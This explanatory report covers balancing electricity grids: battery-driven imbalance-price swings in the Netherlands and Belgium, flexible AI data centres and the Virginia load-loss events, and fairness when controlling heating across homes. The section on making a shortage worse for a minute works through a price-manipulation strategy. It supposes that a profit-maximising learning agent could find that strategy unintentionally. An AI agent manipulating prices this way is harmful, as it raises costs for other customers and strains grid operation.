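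Reactions to the published data probably caused the swings, but this has not been proven. Two industry bodies, Energie-Nederland and Energy Storage NL, accepted that the swings were real and harmful but objected that nobody knew exactly which companies were responsible. Part of the increase from 40 to 60 MW may also be seasonal, because it compares winter with summer, when the grid has far more solar power. Wind and solar farms may have contributed as well as batteries. TenneT saw the fast reactions mainly when prices for reducing output were low, which is when these farms gain by switching off.

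TenneT responded by delaying the data. According to the two industry bodies, the change took effect at 09:00 on 3 December 2024 and the new delay was five minutes. TenneT intended it as a temporary measure to discourage reactions. The delay was still just over five minutes in March 2025, according to *LS-netcongestie door kortetermijnmarktprikkels* (van Cappellen and Groenewegen, 2025), a report for Netbeheer Nederland.

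The effect appears to have been small. At a meeting on 13 February 2025, TenneT reported that the swings had become slightly less severe but were still larger than it could manage well. *The Dutch Imbalance Market* (2025), an October blog post by Spectral, a company that builds models to forecast these prices, reported that the delay had previously been two minutes and that regulation state 2 was equally common under both delays. It also reported that TenneT had reversed the change and was adjusting the software that dispatches its reserves instead. TenneT's page now mentions only a delay of "a few minutes", which is consistent with a reversal but does not confirm it.

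The reports from TenneT and Spectral are compatible because smaller swings can still cross from shortage to surplus and trigger the two prices. Neither report separates the effect of the delay from that of the season or the growing number of fast devices.

### A speed limit that nobody could enforce

TenneT also wanted to slow the reactions themselves. Netbeheer Nederland proposed that units reacting to the published data change their output by no more than 20% of their maximum capacity per minute, or 100 MW per minute for units above 500 MW. TenneT explained that its reserves cannot respond faster than 20% per minute. If the market moves faster, the reserves respond too late and amplify the swing.

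The industry bodies objected that the limit would become less effective as more batteries were installed. Under a limit of 20% per minute, 1 GW of batteries needs five minutes to reach full power, but 5 GW of batteries can change their combined output by 1 GW in one minute.

Enforcement was the more immediate difficulty. The limit would have applied only to reactions to the published data. A company could still have adjusted its units as fast as it liked to correct an imbalance in its own portfolio, for example when a solar farm produced less than expected. The two actions look the same from outside. The grid operators withdrew the proposal on 15 January 2026. Netbeheer Nederland's *Intrekken codewijzigingsvoorstel operationele maximale regelsnelheid* (2026), the letter of withdrawal, explains that the regulator could not see how they would check which units were reacting to the data. It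 promises a broader proposal later in the year.

A limit on all fast changes, whatever their purpose, would be easier to check with a meter. But it would also slow companies that are correcting their own imbalances, a concern Energie-Nederland raised when TenneT discussed a general limit.

### When more batteries stop helping

The Dutch records show large swings but not what would have happened with fewer batteries. Bruninx, Karimi Madahi and colleagues (2026), in *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models*, simulated this for Belgium. They added batteries that reacted to prices published two minutes late to the country's minute-by-minute imbalance for 2023. Each battery discharged at full power above one price, charged at full power below another and otherwise did nothing. The researchers set these thresholds from 2022 prices and made some owners more willing to take risks than others.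 After each reaction, the model recalculated the imbalance, the reserves that Elia needed and the next price.

The first 200 MW of added batteries reduced balancing costs by about 12.5%. Costs rose again as more batteries were added, and from 450 MW they were higher than without the batteries. Elia was then paying for reserves to correct the batteries' overshoot, and the imbalance payments did not cover the full cost.

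Profit per megawatt fell as more batteries joined, but owners still made money at 450 MW. The market therefore gave them no incentive to stop adding batteries when doing so began to have a clear side effect, higher costs for everyone else.

Much of the harm does not show up in quarter-hour accounts. As the simulated fleet grew, large minute-by-minute imbalances became more common, while the quarter-hour averages hardly changed. For example, a surplus of 300 MW for half of a quarter-hour and a shortage of 300 MW for the other half average to zero, but the operator has to deal with both.

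The thresholds of 200 and 450 MW are specific to the model. The 2023 data already include the reactions of companies that followed prices that year, so the thresholds refer to additional batteries, not the total Belgium can accommodate. The model leaves out reserves shared with neighbouring countries, which would probably reduce the cost of an overshoot. Its simulated batteries also never adjust their behaviour after losses. Bruninx and colleagues suggest that operators encourage companies to use software that accounts for its own effect on the price and for the reactions of others.

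The price formula made some difference. Under Elia's current formula, a small amount of expensive reserve can set the price for a whole quarter-hour. A formula that weights each reserve by the volume used produced fewer extreme prices, and it gave the lowest costs with 300 MW of batteries or more. With fewer batteries, the current formula was cheaper because its stronger price signal attracted more help with balancing the grid.

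### Making the shortage worse for a minute

Software that accounts for its own effect on the price may exploit that effect in ways that harm the grid. This is possible because companies settle their energy over 15 minutes, while events within a single minute can determine the price.

Suppose the grid is 100 MW short and a company with a battery plans to supply 10 MWh more than scheduled in the quarter-hour. Discharging the battery steadily at 40 MW would reduce the shortage to 60 MW. Instead, the company charges it at 60 MW for one minute, which raises the shortage to 160 MW and forces the operator to use a more expensive reserve. It then discharges at about 47 MW for the other 14 minutes and still delivers its 10 MWh. If the minute of charging raises the price for the quarter-hour from €150 to €250 per MWh, the company earns €2,500 instead of €1,500. Companies that supply less than scheduled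 pay the higher price.

*Gaming Strategies in European Imbalance Settlement Mechanisms* (Karimi Madahi, Bruninx and colleagues, 2025) modelled a profit-maximizing battery under the Belgian and Dutch rules and found that gaming strategies could work in both countries. The Dutch price follows the most extreme bid in the quarter-hour, so one minute can be enough to set it. Belgium averages the prices of its automatic reserves, so a single minute has less effect, but gaming is still possible.

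The result shows a flaw in the rules but does not show that any company has exploited it. The model assumed advance knowledge of the imbalance and every reserve bid. A real operator would have to forecast both, and a wrong forecast could leave the battery charging at a high price with no gain. A company that used the strategy deliberately would also risk a fine for market manipulation. But an agent trained only to maximize profit could find the strategy without anyone intending it to, because its objective rewards profit from a price it raised itself as much as profit from a price that rose by chance.

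The risk that companies will create imbalances on purpose limits how far operators can go in publishing faster data. At the February 2025 meeting, Energie-Nederland asked whether companies would stop in time if they could see the imbalance in real time. TenneT agreed in principle, and the example of the 200 MW shortage supports this. But TenneT feared that companies could then create imbalances when it paid them to do so, and it did not intend to publish the imbalance in real time.

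### Should operators publish less?

Netbeheer Nederland rejected withholding the data altogether because TenneT would have to buy more reserves, taking flexible plants and batteries away from other uses such as relieving congested wires. Tolstrup and colleagues add that companies react to imbalance prices even where the law forbids it, because doing so is still profitable. Without public data, those reactions would come mainly from large companies with good forecasts, while other companies would have to guess.

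A study commissioned by the Swedish research organisation Energiforsk is broadly favourable to passive balancing. Its strongest evidence is Belgium's experience after 2012, but Elia changed its price formula at the same time as it improved its data, so the benefit of publishing data alone is unclear. Bob Hebb, who co-wrote the study, had presented the scheme on Elia's behalf in 2017. The study does acknowledge that publishing data frequently can contribute to overshoot, and that batteries create a further problem at the end of each quarter-hour. By then the price is easier to predict, so a battery can wait and deliver its energy in a short burst. Supplying 10 MWh takes 40 MW over the full 15 minutes, but 200 MW over the last three.

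The case for open data is therefore strong while little capacity reacts to it, but weakens once the reactions exceed the imbalance. Van Cappellen and Groenewegen put the typical maximum Dutch imbalance at about 500 MW, half the amplitude of the swings the grid operators recorded. In at least some hours, the Netherlands has probably passed the point where more fast reactions help.

According to Tolstrup and colleagues, Elia plans to respond by publishing forecasts of the imbalance price, which are meant to guide companies' reactions and prevent oscillations. It also wants a tool that accounts for the expected reactions before it activates reserves, and it is considering limits on how fast batteries can change their output.

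A price forecast helps only if it accounts for how batteries will respond to it. Suppose reserves cost €80 per MWh plus €1 for every megawatt in use, and 400 MW of batteries respond at prices spread evenly between €100 and €300. Without the batteries, a shortage of 200 MW would lead to a price of €280. If Elia publishes that figure, 360 MW of batteries respond and create a surplus of 160 MW. If it publishes €160, only 120 MW respond, and reserves supply the remaining 80 MW at €160, as forecast.

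The calculation fails if all the batteries have the same threshold. If they all react at €150, any published price brings either 400 MW or nothing, and no forecast comes true. Variation in owners' thresholds makes the response predictable, as it does in day-ahead markets. Learning agents adjust their thresholds as they discover which forecasts prove accurate, so Elia would have to keep estimating their response from recent behaviour. An update to widely used software could make its estimate wrong for thousands of batteries at once.

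### A national price on local wires

The imbalance price, like the day-ahead price, does not account for neighbourhood transformers. In the ten-home example, three cars charging together bring the load to 27 kW. If one 4 kW home battery then charges in response to a national surplus, the load rises to 31 kW and exceeds the transformer's rating.

Van Cappellen and Groenewegen estimated how often this kind of conflict could occur in a Dutch neighbourhood where 10% of homes have a battery. They combined imbalance prices from 2023 with the number of electric cars, heat pumps and solar panels expected by 2030. In about 200 quarter-hours a year, or 0.6% of the time, devices that followed the imbalance price could raise the local peak. At most other times, the national signal did not conflict with local conditions. Their calculation is exploratory, and they expect the number to fall as large batteries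 compete for the same limited imbalance and tax changes make trading less attractive for households.

Network operators have particular trouble with these peaks because the imbalance price gives them only a few minutes' warning, whereas they can predict a rebound peak caused by day-ahead prices the evening before.

An imbalance price that varied with local congestion could reduce the conflict. During a national surplus, a household would earn less for charging if its transformer was heavily loaded, and the full price if the transformer had ample spare capacity. The network operator would need to forecast each transformer's load minutes ahead, and van Cappellen and Groenewegen identify the lack of such forecasts as a main obstacle to any precise local scheme. An agent might also still profit from overloading the transformer when the national price is extreme, as it might under the payments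 to aggregators that Samende and colleagues propose.

For the next few years, they recommend voluntary agreements between network operators and the companies that control home batteries and cars. The restrictions would apply only near transformer stations at risk of overload, and only on days when congestion threatens, roughly one winter day in five. Later, a binding contract could require companies to reduce power when the network operator signals. The recommendations also include a technical safeguard that can reduce the devices' power as a last resort before a neighbourhood loses its supply, because contracts may not prevent every overload.

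## Data centres that move or drop computing load

A scheduling agent in a large data centre can control more than a hundred megawatts, compared with a few kilowatts in a home, so a few operators following the same signal can affect a whole grid. Simulations suggest that this raises other customers' costs when each operator optimizes alone. The large disturbances so far have come from protection settings rather than scheduling. In Virginia, data centres with similar settings disconnected from the grid together after faults on power lines.

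### Which jobs can wait or move

Training an AI model can take weeks, and the software saves its progress at intervals, so a scheduler can pause the job and resume it later. The scheduler can't delay a chatbot's reply as long, because the user expects an answer within seconds.

*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that uses these differences. When a grid operator asks for a reduction, or when carbon intensity (the emissions per unit of electricity) rises, the controller lowers the power limit on chips running low-priority jobs and pauses or delays some of those jobs. It learns from earlier runs how much power each step will save.

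A scheduler can also send work to another region, but distance rules this out for some jobs. Pyltsov and Zeng (2026), in *Locational Marginal Pricing of Compute*, simulated three sites and allowed chat requests 50 milliseconds for the trip to a data centre and back. The nearest alternative site was 60 milliseconds away, so chat requests had to stay local. Requests from software agents were allowed 100 milliseconds, so they could move.

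Lin and Chien (2023), in *Adapting Datacenter Capacity for Greener Datacenters and Grid*, modelled delayed work as a backlog. If a site draws $c_t$ megawatts in hour $t$ and needs $\bar c$ on average, the backlog is

$$B_t = B_{t-1} + (\bar c - c_t), \qquad B_{24} = 0$$

Under the second condition, the site must finish all delayed work by the end of the day. Each of their sites needs 140 MW on average and can draw between 80 and 200 MW. A site that runs at 80 MW for three hours therefore has to make up 180 MWh, for example by running at 200 MW for three hours. Going from 80 to 200 MW adds as much demand as 17,000 home chargers of 7 kW each.

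This range was well beyond normal practice in 2023, when operators shifted only a few per cent of their capacity. But the workloads may allow it. Lin and Chien cite Google data in which jobs that could take up to 24 hours made up about 40% of resource use.

### When every site follows the same signal

Lin and Chien placed 30 of these sites in a model of California's grid, where they made up about 10% of demand. In the simplest version, each site adjusted its power use independently, based on how the whole grid's current carbon intensity compared with the day's average. On one simulated spring day, all the sites cut their power at 04:00 and raised it at 14:00. Their combined demand exceeded the clean power available, so fossil-fuel plants had to produce more. Total emissions rose by 8% of what the data centres would have caused that day at constant power. Lin and Chien call this "overshifting".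 It works like a rebound peak, except that a few companies can cause it.

Prices that varied by grid location worked better because they gave the sites different incentives. The table shows the results when wind supplied up to 60% of the grid's energy.

| How the sites decided | Reduction in data-centre emissions |
|---|---|
| Alone, comparing the local price with its daily average | 5.4% |
| As above, but coordinators limited the combined change in each hour | 7.3% |
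| Alone, with hourly price forecasts and changes of at most 40 MW per hour | 10% |
| With a fixed plan that each site shared with the grid operator a day ahead | 12.6% |

The last two arrangements use almost the same algorithm. Sharing the plan helps because the grid operator can choose power plants to suit the coming load, much as Lavin and Hale found for forecasts of car charging. Even a plan shared one hour ahead did as well as the best arrangement without sharing. However, a 12.6% cut in data-centre emissions reduced the whole grid's emissions by only 1.6%.

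The effect on other customers depended more strongly on coordination. When sites followed average carbon intensity alone, the cost of running the power system rose by up to 6%. Other customers paid higher prices, especially when there was little wind. With shared plans, system costs fell by up to 2.5% and other customers' prices did not rise at any level of wind power.

Uncoordinated shifting could also raise the data centres' own power price by $20 to $50 per MWh. Their operators therefore have a reason to coordinate, unlike the owners of the simulated Belgian batteries. But an operator that limits its own shifting still pays the higher price if its competitors do not limit theirs.

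An earlier simulation by Lin, Zavala and Chien (2021), *Evaluating Coupling Models for Cloud Datacenters and Power Grids*, compared keeping data-centre load constant with optimizing it locally or across the grid. Shifting load could lower system costs by 3% and the data centres' power costs by 16.9%, but it could also raise costs for both data centres and other customers.

Lin and Chien assumed that the grid operator had accurate forecasts of wind and demand, which favours shared plans. A plan fixed a day ahead would work less well if the forecast wind did not arrive. Companies may also not want to reveal their plans, although Lin and Chien point out that the local utility already has years of data on each site's power use.

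Another approach includes computing in the electricity market. *Flexibility from Networks of Data Centers* (2019) proposed market rules that would let the grid operator account for computing that can move between places and times. Pyltsov and Zeng add a price for the computing, so users can see when their jobs strain the grid. In their example, restricting the lines to one 25 MW site raised the electricity price there from $57 to $2,413 per MWh, and the site cut its power from 21.8 to 12.1 MW. All chat and agent requests still went through, but users who valued their offline jobs least dropped out, and 86% of those jobs remained. Pyltsov and Zeng also set the cost of cutting off other customers at $50,000 per MWh, high enough that no computing job could outbid them. The test grid is tiny, and the model does not yet include delaying jobs.

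### Trials on real clusters

Emerald AI, the company that makes the controller Williams and colleagues describe, tested it in London in December 2025. *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, 2026) reports on five days of tests on a cluster of 96 AI chips that drew 130 kW. The transmission company National Grid and the research institute EPRI sent 22 requests for power changes, some without warning. One request simulated the British power failure of August 2019, and the cluster cut its power by 30% within 40 seconds. A 40% cut took about a minute. In another test, the cluster held a 10% cut for ten hours while the highest-priority jobs ran at 98.8% of their normal speed. The requests included more than 200 power targets, and the cluster met all of them.

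These are good results for a single cluster. The controller had no advance information about which jobs would arrive or when. But the companies that ran the trial chose the mix of jobs, mostly training and fine-tuning, which are among the easiest to slow down. The cuts fell on lower-priority jobs, whose owners might object in a commercial data centre. The companies also wrote the report, which compares the cluster's speed to that of industrial batteries. Williams and colleagues, writing about the same trial, compare it more cautiously to some reserve and emergency demand-response programs.

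The trial was also small. A 40% cut from 130 kW is a reduction of 52 kW, about what seven car chargers draw. Emerald AI and its partners planned a site of nearly 100 MW in Virginia for 2026, where the controller would also have to manage cooling for thousands of chips.

Delayed work can cause a new peak when a request to cut power ends. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025) describes an earlier trial in Phoenix that guarded against this. A cluster of 256 chips cut its power use by 25% for three hours, then raised it gradually over 15 minutes, staying below its level before the cut. If many sites resumed work at the same moment, each would need a similar limit.

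Williams and colleagues also tested moving work between two 60 kW clusters in Ashburn, Virginia, and Chicago. They limited the power of the Ashburn chips for three hours, and routing software sent some requests to Chicago, where power use rose by 3.1 kW. In Ashburn, the average wait for the start of an answer grew by about 30 milliseconds. A benchmarking tool generated the requests, although the researchers describe them as live traffic.

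The routing software chose between the clusters by response time and had no information about the grid in Chicago. An extra 3.1 kW does no harm there, but a large operator that moved 100 MW this way could overload one region while relieving another. Its software would not detect the overload as long as responses stayed fast.

In London, the grid partners specified the size of each cut, so they knew in advance how much demand would fall. With a price or carbon signal, each site chooses its own response. Simulated data centres caused harm when several large sites followed the same signal, and no trial has yet tested that situation.

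### How 1,500 MW left the grid in Virginia

Protection settings caused the Virginia event of 10 July 2024. No optimizing agent was involved, and nobody was trying to save money or cut carbon emissions, but the event is still the clearest record of what can happen when automatic systems at this scale all respond in the same way.

According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025), a lightning arrestor, a device that protects a line from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line at about 19:00 and caused a permanent short circuit. Equipment at both ends disconnected the line and then tried to reconnect it, which is normal because many faults clear by themselves. This one did not, so every attempt caused another fault. Voltage in the area dipped six times in 82 seconds, falling to between 25% and 40% of its normal level for less than a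 tenth of a second each time.

Data centres keep batteries or flywheels ready to take over during a voltage dip. With ordinary battery systems, the load usually returns to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But many of the sites also had a control that counts dips. Typically, after three dips within one minute, it moves the whole site to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. This is a sensible precaution for a single owner, since repeated dips may mean the supply is about to fail.

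At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of load disconnected from the grid and stayed off for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, as much as 214,000 home chargers draw. All of it was data-centre load, and the utility's own equipment had disconnected none of it.

Both automatic systems worked as intended, but together they caused the harm. No site would have counted three dips if the counting period had been ten seconds instead of a minute. If the line had made only one attempt to reconnect, there would have been only two dips. Some load would probably have disconnected from the grid anyway, because backup systems with a flywheel and diesel engine can switch over after a single dip. These systems usually have to be switched back by hand.

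With less demand on the grid, frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7% above nominal, and operators switched off voltage-support equipment. NERC judged that neither reached a dangerous level. The event occurred on one of the largest grids in the world, which helped limit its effects. On Britain's much smaller grid, the sudden loss of 1.38 GW of generation in August 2019 contributed to a fall in frequency to 48.8 hertz.

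### A larger loss in two waves

PJM, the system operator for a region that includes Virginia, reports a similar loss of about 1,500 MW in the same area on 17 February 2025. A much larger loss began at 07:56 on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia out of service and data centres with a combined load of 2,970 MW began moving to backup power. The drop in load raised the voltage, which caused a second group of data centres, with a load of 1,099 MW, to leave the grid as well.

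According to these preliminary findings, the total was about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of the two waves. PJM's demand fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. PJM quickly reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, compared with the 30 minutes the rules allow.

The second wave is more worrying than the size of the loss. In 2024, most of the sites reacted to the same fault, but in 2026 some reacted to the effect of other sites' reactions. A planner who tests each data centre against a fault on a line would therefore underestimate how much load the grid could lose.

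### Rules for large computing loads

The obvious remedy is a ride-through requirement, a rule that equipment must stay connected during short disturbances. PJM had the same problem with wind and solar farms, whose electronics disconnected during minor faults, and approved voluntary guidelines for them in 2019.

Data centres are being built faster than the rules for them are being written. NERC (2026) has analysed many such losses of data-centre load since 2022, in Texas and on the eastern grid, and reports that planning studies had not predicted them. It sent grid companies a set of recommendations in September 2025. In April 2026 its board voted for a rare Level 3 alert, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026) describes as an urgent call to take specific steps. One step, according to EEPower's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten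 Grid Reliability*, is to coordinate protection settings so that data centres stay connected when a fault clears normally. But NERC's standards did not apply to data centres, so it could press only the companies that supply them with power.

On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest loss, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to write enforceable standards. The first set is due by 31 December. PJM expects it to leave out minimum ride-through requirements, which should follow in 2027. The draft standards cover computing loads of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). MISO, the system operator for much of the central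 United States, has proposed its own requirements, which also start at 50 MW but have a separate category for sites with at least 25 MW of computing equipment (Howland, 2026, *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal*).

A size threshold spares small sites paperwork, but those sites can still cause a large loss of load together. Ten 40 MW sites with the same dip counter could drop 400 MW at once, even though each is below the threshold.

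Ride-through rules would also not prevent overshifting, because a site that raises its power by 120 MW to follow a price stays connected. A limit on how fast a site may change its power would cover both cases. NERC's incident review recommends such limits for sites that connect or reconnect, and they would be easier to enforce than the withdrawn Dutch speed limit for batteries. However, if a strict limit also applied to reductions, it would forbid the 40-second response that made the London cluster useful in an emergency, so it would need an exception for cuts that the grid operator requests.

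## How control of 25 buildings divides discomfort and cost

Low-priority jobs slowed down when the London computing cluster cut its power use, but when a group of homes does the same in winter, some rooms get colder, and the control software determines which. Mohammadi, Kramer and Nagy (2026), in *Coordination Architecture Shapes Continuous Demand Response Outcomes in Building Districts*, simulated this for 25 homes under five controllers. People outside such a scheme keep their rooms warm, but they help to pay for the local network and may lose cheap hours of electricity to their neighbours' software.

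### Five ways to hold a flat load

The simulated homes are in Vermont's cold climate, and their indoor temperatures should stay between 20 and 24 °C. Each home has 82 to 307 square metres of floor space, a heat pump, solar panels and a battery of 8 to 24.5 kWh. An aggregator wants the district to draw the same total power every hour, equal to its average consumption without control. Most demand-response programs are meant only to reduce power use at busy times. The researchers chose the harder task to bring out differences between the controllers.

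| Controller | Who decides | What it sees each hour |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Each home | Its own temperature and battery, and the clock |
| Central optimization | One program | Every home's temperature and battery, the district's load and target, a thermal model of each home, perfect forecasts |
| Independent learning agents | Each home | Its own data and the district's target |
| Jointly trained agents | Each home | The same, but a shared evaluator saw the whole district during training |
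| Hybrid | One program for the batteries, a learning agent in each home for the heating | The program sees the district's load and target, the agents see their own homes |

The fixed rules charge each battery from 22:00 to 08:00, discharge it from 14:00 to 21:00 and leave the heating to a thermostat. The central program plans the next twelve hours for all heat pumps and batteries, carries out the first hour and then plans again, a method called model predictive control. The learning agents trained on a simulated January. They all received the same reward, which fell when the district missed its target or when the average home left the comfort range. The results below are from February, and no controller had used that month's data before the test.

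| Controller | Average bias | Hourly error | Hours outside comfort range | Discomfort per home (degree-hours) | Spread of effort (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 42.3% | 74.6% | 14.1% | 26.8 | – |
| Central optimization | 8.8% | 56.7% | 24.8% | 105.9 | 1.85 |
| Independent agents | 24.8% | 61.5% | 17.5% | 46.9 | 1.70 |
| Jointly trained agents | 37.8% | 71.7% | 19.2% | 125.6 | 1.19 |
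| Hybrid | 4.8% | 57.1% | 16.8% | 102.5 | 1.18 |

A degree-hour is one hour spent one degree outside the comfort range. The spread of effort measures how much the change in load, relative to the fixed rules, varies between homes in a typical hour. A low figure means the homes contribute about equally.

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that the hybrid strikes the best balance. It has the lowest bias, the most even effort and fewer uncomfortable hours than any controller except the fixed rules, but its results in the other columns are less favourable.

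Bias is an average over the month, so hours above the target cancel hours below it. A district that drew 50% too much half the time and 50% too little the other half would have no bias. The hourly error does not cancel in this way, and no controller brought it below 56%, so none of them held the load flat. The hybrid was no better than central optimization on this measure. In January its hourly error was 88%, compared with 39% for the central program.

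The batteries probably contribute little to the low bias. A battery gives back most of the energy it takes in, so over four weeks it can hardly change the district's average load. The heat pumps must have used less electricity than under the fixed rules, and the average load did fall in all 25 homes.

Under central optimization, the average home spent 167 of February's 672 hours outside the comfort range, by an average of 0.64 degrees. Under the hybrid, it spent only 113 hours outside the range, but by an average of 0.91 degrees. A family that minds any hour below 20 °C would prefer the hybrid, but one that mainly minds deep cold might not. The independent agents caused less than half as much discomfort as either, and their hourly error was only about five percentage points higher.

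The comparison also mixes the structure of control with other differences. The learning agents receive the target but not the district's current demand, so they cannot help correct it when it is, for example, 20 kW too high. Sending them this figure might improve their results considerably. Each controller also ran with a single weighting of comfort against accuracy, and a central program that gave comfort more weight would presumably leave fewer rooms cold. These results are therefore too weak to support the claim that the architecture determines the trade-off, although Mohammadi and colleagues point out that all the best entries in a 2022 competition with more than 600 participants were also hybrids.

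### How a good total can hide cold rooms

Apart from a small term that discourages heavy use of the heat pumps, the central program minimizes

$$\sum_k \Big( w_1\,(y_k - r)^2 + w_2 \sum_i v_{i,k} \Big)$$

where $y_k$ is the district's load in hour $k$, $r$ is the target, $v_{i,k}$ is the number of degrees by which home $i$ is outside the comfort range, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are weights. The first part contains only the total load, so five homes that each cut 5 kW count the same as 25 homes that each cut 1 kW. The second part adds up discomfort without regard to who has it. One home that is 5 degrees too cold costs as much as 25 homes that are 0.2 degrees too cold.

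The program also has a model of how fast each home cools, so it can find the homes where a given cut in power adds least to total discomfort, and nothing makes it stop using them after the first hour. In the simulation, it repeatedly made its largest corrections in a few homes with high demand.

The homes whose load changed most were not always the most uncomfortable. Under central optimization, one home of 307 square metres drew far more power than under the fixed rules but spent hardly any more time outside the comfort range. A home about half that size reduced its average load only slightly and was persistently too cold.

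An even spread of effort is weak evidence that homes are treated fairly. The jointly trained agents spread their effort almost as evenly as the hybrid, yet they caused the most discomfort of all, with large and lasting deviations in some homes. The measure of effort includes battery power, which residents don't feel, and it counts a kilowatt-hour the same in a large house as in a small one.

The spread also covers only one hour at a time. If one home in 25 contributed 1 kWh more than each of the others in every hour of February, the spread would be 0.2 kWh, far below any figure in the table, but that home would contribute 672 kWh more than each of its neighbours over the month. Homes that took turns contributing more would have a large spread in each hour but equal totals for the month.

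CityLearn, the simulator that Mohammadi and colleagues used, made such effects impossible to detect in its first version. The paper *CityLearn* (Vázquez-Canteli, Dey and colleagues, 2020) describes how a backup controller overrode any action that would have left a building short of heating or cooling. Researchers could then compare how well their agents shaped electricity demand without any risk to comfort, but a controller that would have left some households cold in practice got the same score as one that would not.

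### Four homes and three measures of fairness

Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984), in *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation*, separate two decisions that are easy to confuse. Someone must first choose what people should have equal amounts of, and only then can a formula measure how equal the amounts are. For $n$ people with amounts $x_1, \dots, x_n$, their index is

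$$J = \frac{\left(\sum_i x_i\right)^2}{n \sum_i x_i^2}$$

Jain's fairness index is 1 when everyone gets the same amount. If $k$ of $n$ people share everything equally and the rest get nothing, it is $k/n$. The index was designed for computer networks but has become a common measure in research on local power grids, according to the review *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* (de Carvalho, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

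Suppose four homes must together cut their heating by 12 kWh on a cold evening. In three of them, each kilowatt-hour cut causes one degree-hour of discomfort. In the fourth, which is badly insulated, it causes three. The table compares four plans. In the last one, a shared battery supplies 8 kWh, so the homes need to cut only 4 kWh.

| Plan | Heating cut in each home (kWh) | Discomfort in each home (degree-hours) | Spread of effort (kWh) | Worst-off home | Jain's index of discomfort |
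|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cuts | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 9 | 0 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Fourth home exempt | 4, 4, 4, 0 | 4, 4, 4, 0 | 1.73 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Equal discomfort | 3.6, 3.6, 3.6, 1.2 | 3.6, 3.6, 3.6, 3.6 | 1.04 | 3.6 | 1 |
| Equal cuts with battery | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.75 |

When the four homes make equal cuts, the spread of effort, measured here as the standard deviation of the cuts, is zero, even though the fourth home has three times as much discomfort as the others. Jain's index is highest when discomfort is equal. But every home is more comfortable in the plan with the battery, and that plan scores best on the worst-off measure.

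Jain's index has two weaknesses as a measure of burden. It is 0.75 both when one home suffers more than the rest and when one home is exempt, although these are opposite ways to treat the badly insulated home. It also rises when every home's discomfort increases by the same amount. If each home in the first row had three more degree-hours of discomfort, the index would rise from 0.75 to 0.89. Jain and his co-authors prove this property for resources, where it makes sense because giving everyone the same extra amount makes the existing differences matter less.

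The worst-off measure counts only the home with the most discomfort, so 3.6 degree-hours in all four homes scores better than 3.7 in one home and none in the others. A designer would do better to report both the average discomfort and that of the worst-off home, and to use Jain's index only to compare plans with about the same total discomfort.

Equal treatment can also increase total discomfort. De Carvalho and colleagues define the "price of fairness" as the share of the best possible total that a fair plan gives up, and they find that few studies calculate it. In the example without the battery, total discomfort is lowest, at 12 degree-hours, when the fourth home is exempt. Equal discomfort raises the total by 20%, to 14.4.

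On a larger scale, sharing discomfort more fairly may require little loss of efficiency or average comfort. *The Optimization Trilemma* (Nikolíc, Zuziak and Pournaras, 2026) used data for 5,600 agents from a power-grid project in the American Pacific Northwest, each of which could choose among ten plans. Discomfort was unequal when the agents aimed only for an even total load, but inequality fell sharply when their objective also included fairness, measured as the standard deviation of discomfort. The best compromises differed far more in fairness than in efficiency or average discomfort, which suggests that a program that ignores fairness may sacrifice a lot of it for a small gain. In the paper's bike-sharing data, where the burden was already nearly equal, including fairness made little difference.

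Even equal discomfort may not mean equal hardship. Three degree-hours are a nuisance to a healthy adult but may be a danger to a newborn baby or a frail pensioner, and neither the temperature nor the meter reading shows who lives in the house. Households also differ in flexibility, and Khalid and Pournaras (2025) warn in *Cooperative Flexibility Exchange* that those with little of it may repeatedly end up with the inconvenient hours. They propose that agents first agree on a schedule that suits the grid and then swap time slots. In their tests, this made households more comfortable, and comfort more equal, without making the total load less even. However, a swap helps only a household that has a slot someone else wants, so it may do little for the least flexible households.

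In the ten-home example, one car has to wait until 06:00. If the same car is last every night, its owner bears the whole risk of being called to work early. Rotating the order makes each owner last one night in ten without changing the load on the transformer.

### Who pays for a larger transformer

The scheme affects people outside it mainly through their bills, which include the cost of strengthening local grids. A few households can cause much of this cost. Heleno and Serès (2026), in *Estimating Distribution Grid Upgrade Costs based on County-level Building Electrification Projections*, give the example of a network with 1,000 customers whose peak demand grows by 5%. The existing equipment may be enough if 500 customers each use 10% more, but upgrades are more likely to be needed if 50 customers double their use, because the growth is concentrated in a few places. When the utility spreads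 the cost evenly, the other 950 customers pay most of it.

But electric cars and heat pumps also increase electricity sales, which can lower the price for everyone. Suppose a local network costs $10 million a year and its customers use 100 million kWh, so it must charge 10 cents per kWh. If electric cars raise consumption by 10%, it only needs to charge 9.1 cents. The saving disappears if upgrades also raise the annual cost by 10%, and if they raise it by more, people without electric cars pay more than before.

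In the United States, the saving seems to have usually been larger. Dong and colleagues studied utilities' sales and prices from 1990 to 2022 and found that when consumption rose by 10%, the average residential price fell by about 4%. Their simulation of power plants gave a similar figure. Relative to income, the lower price helps low-income households without a car most, because they spend a larger share of their budget on electricity. By this estimate, the effect roughly cancels out the advantage richer households get from subsidies for electric cars.

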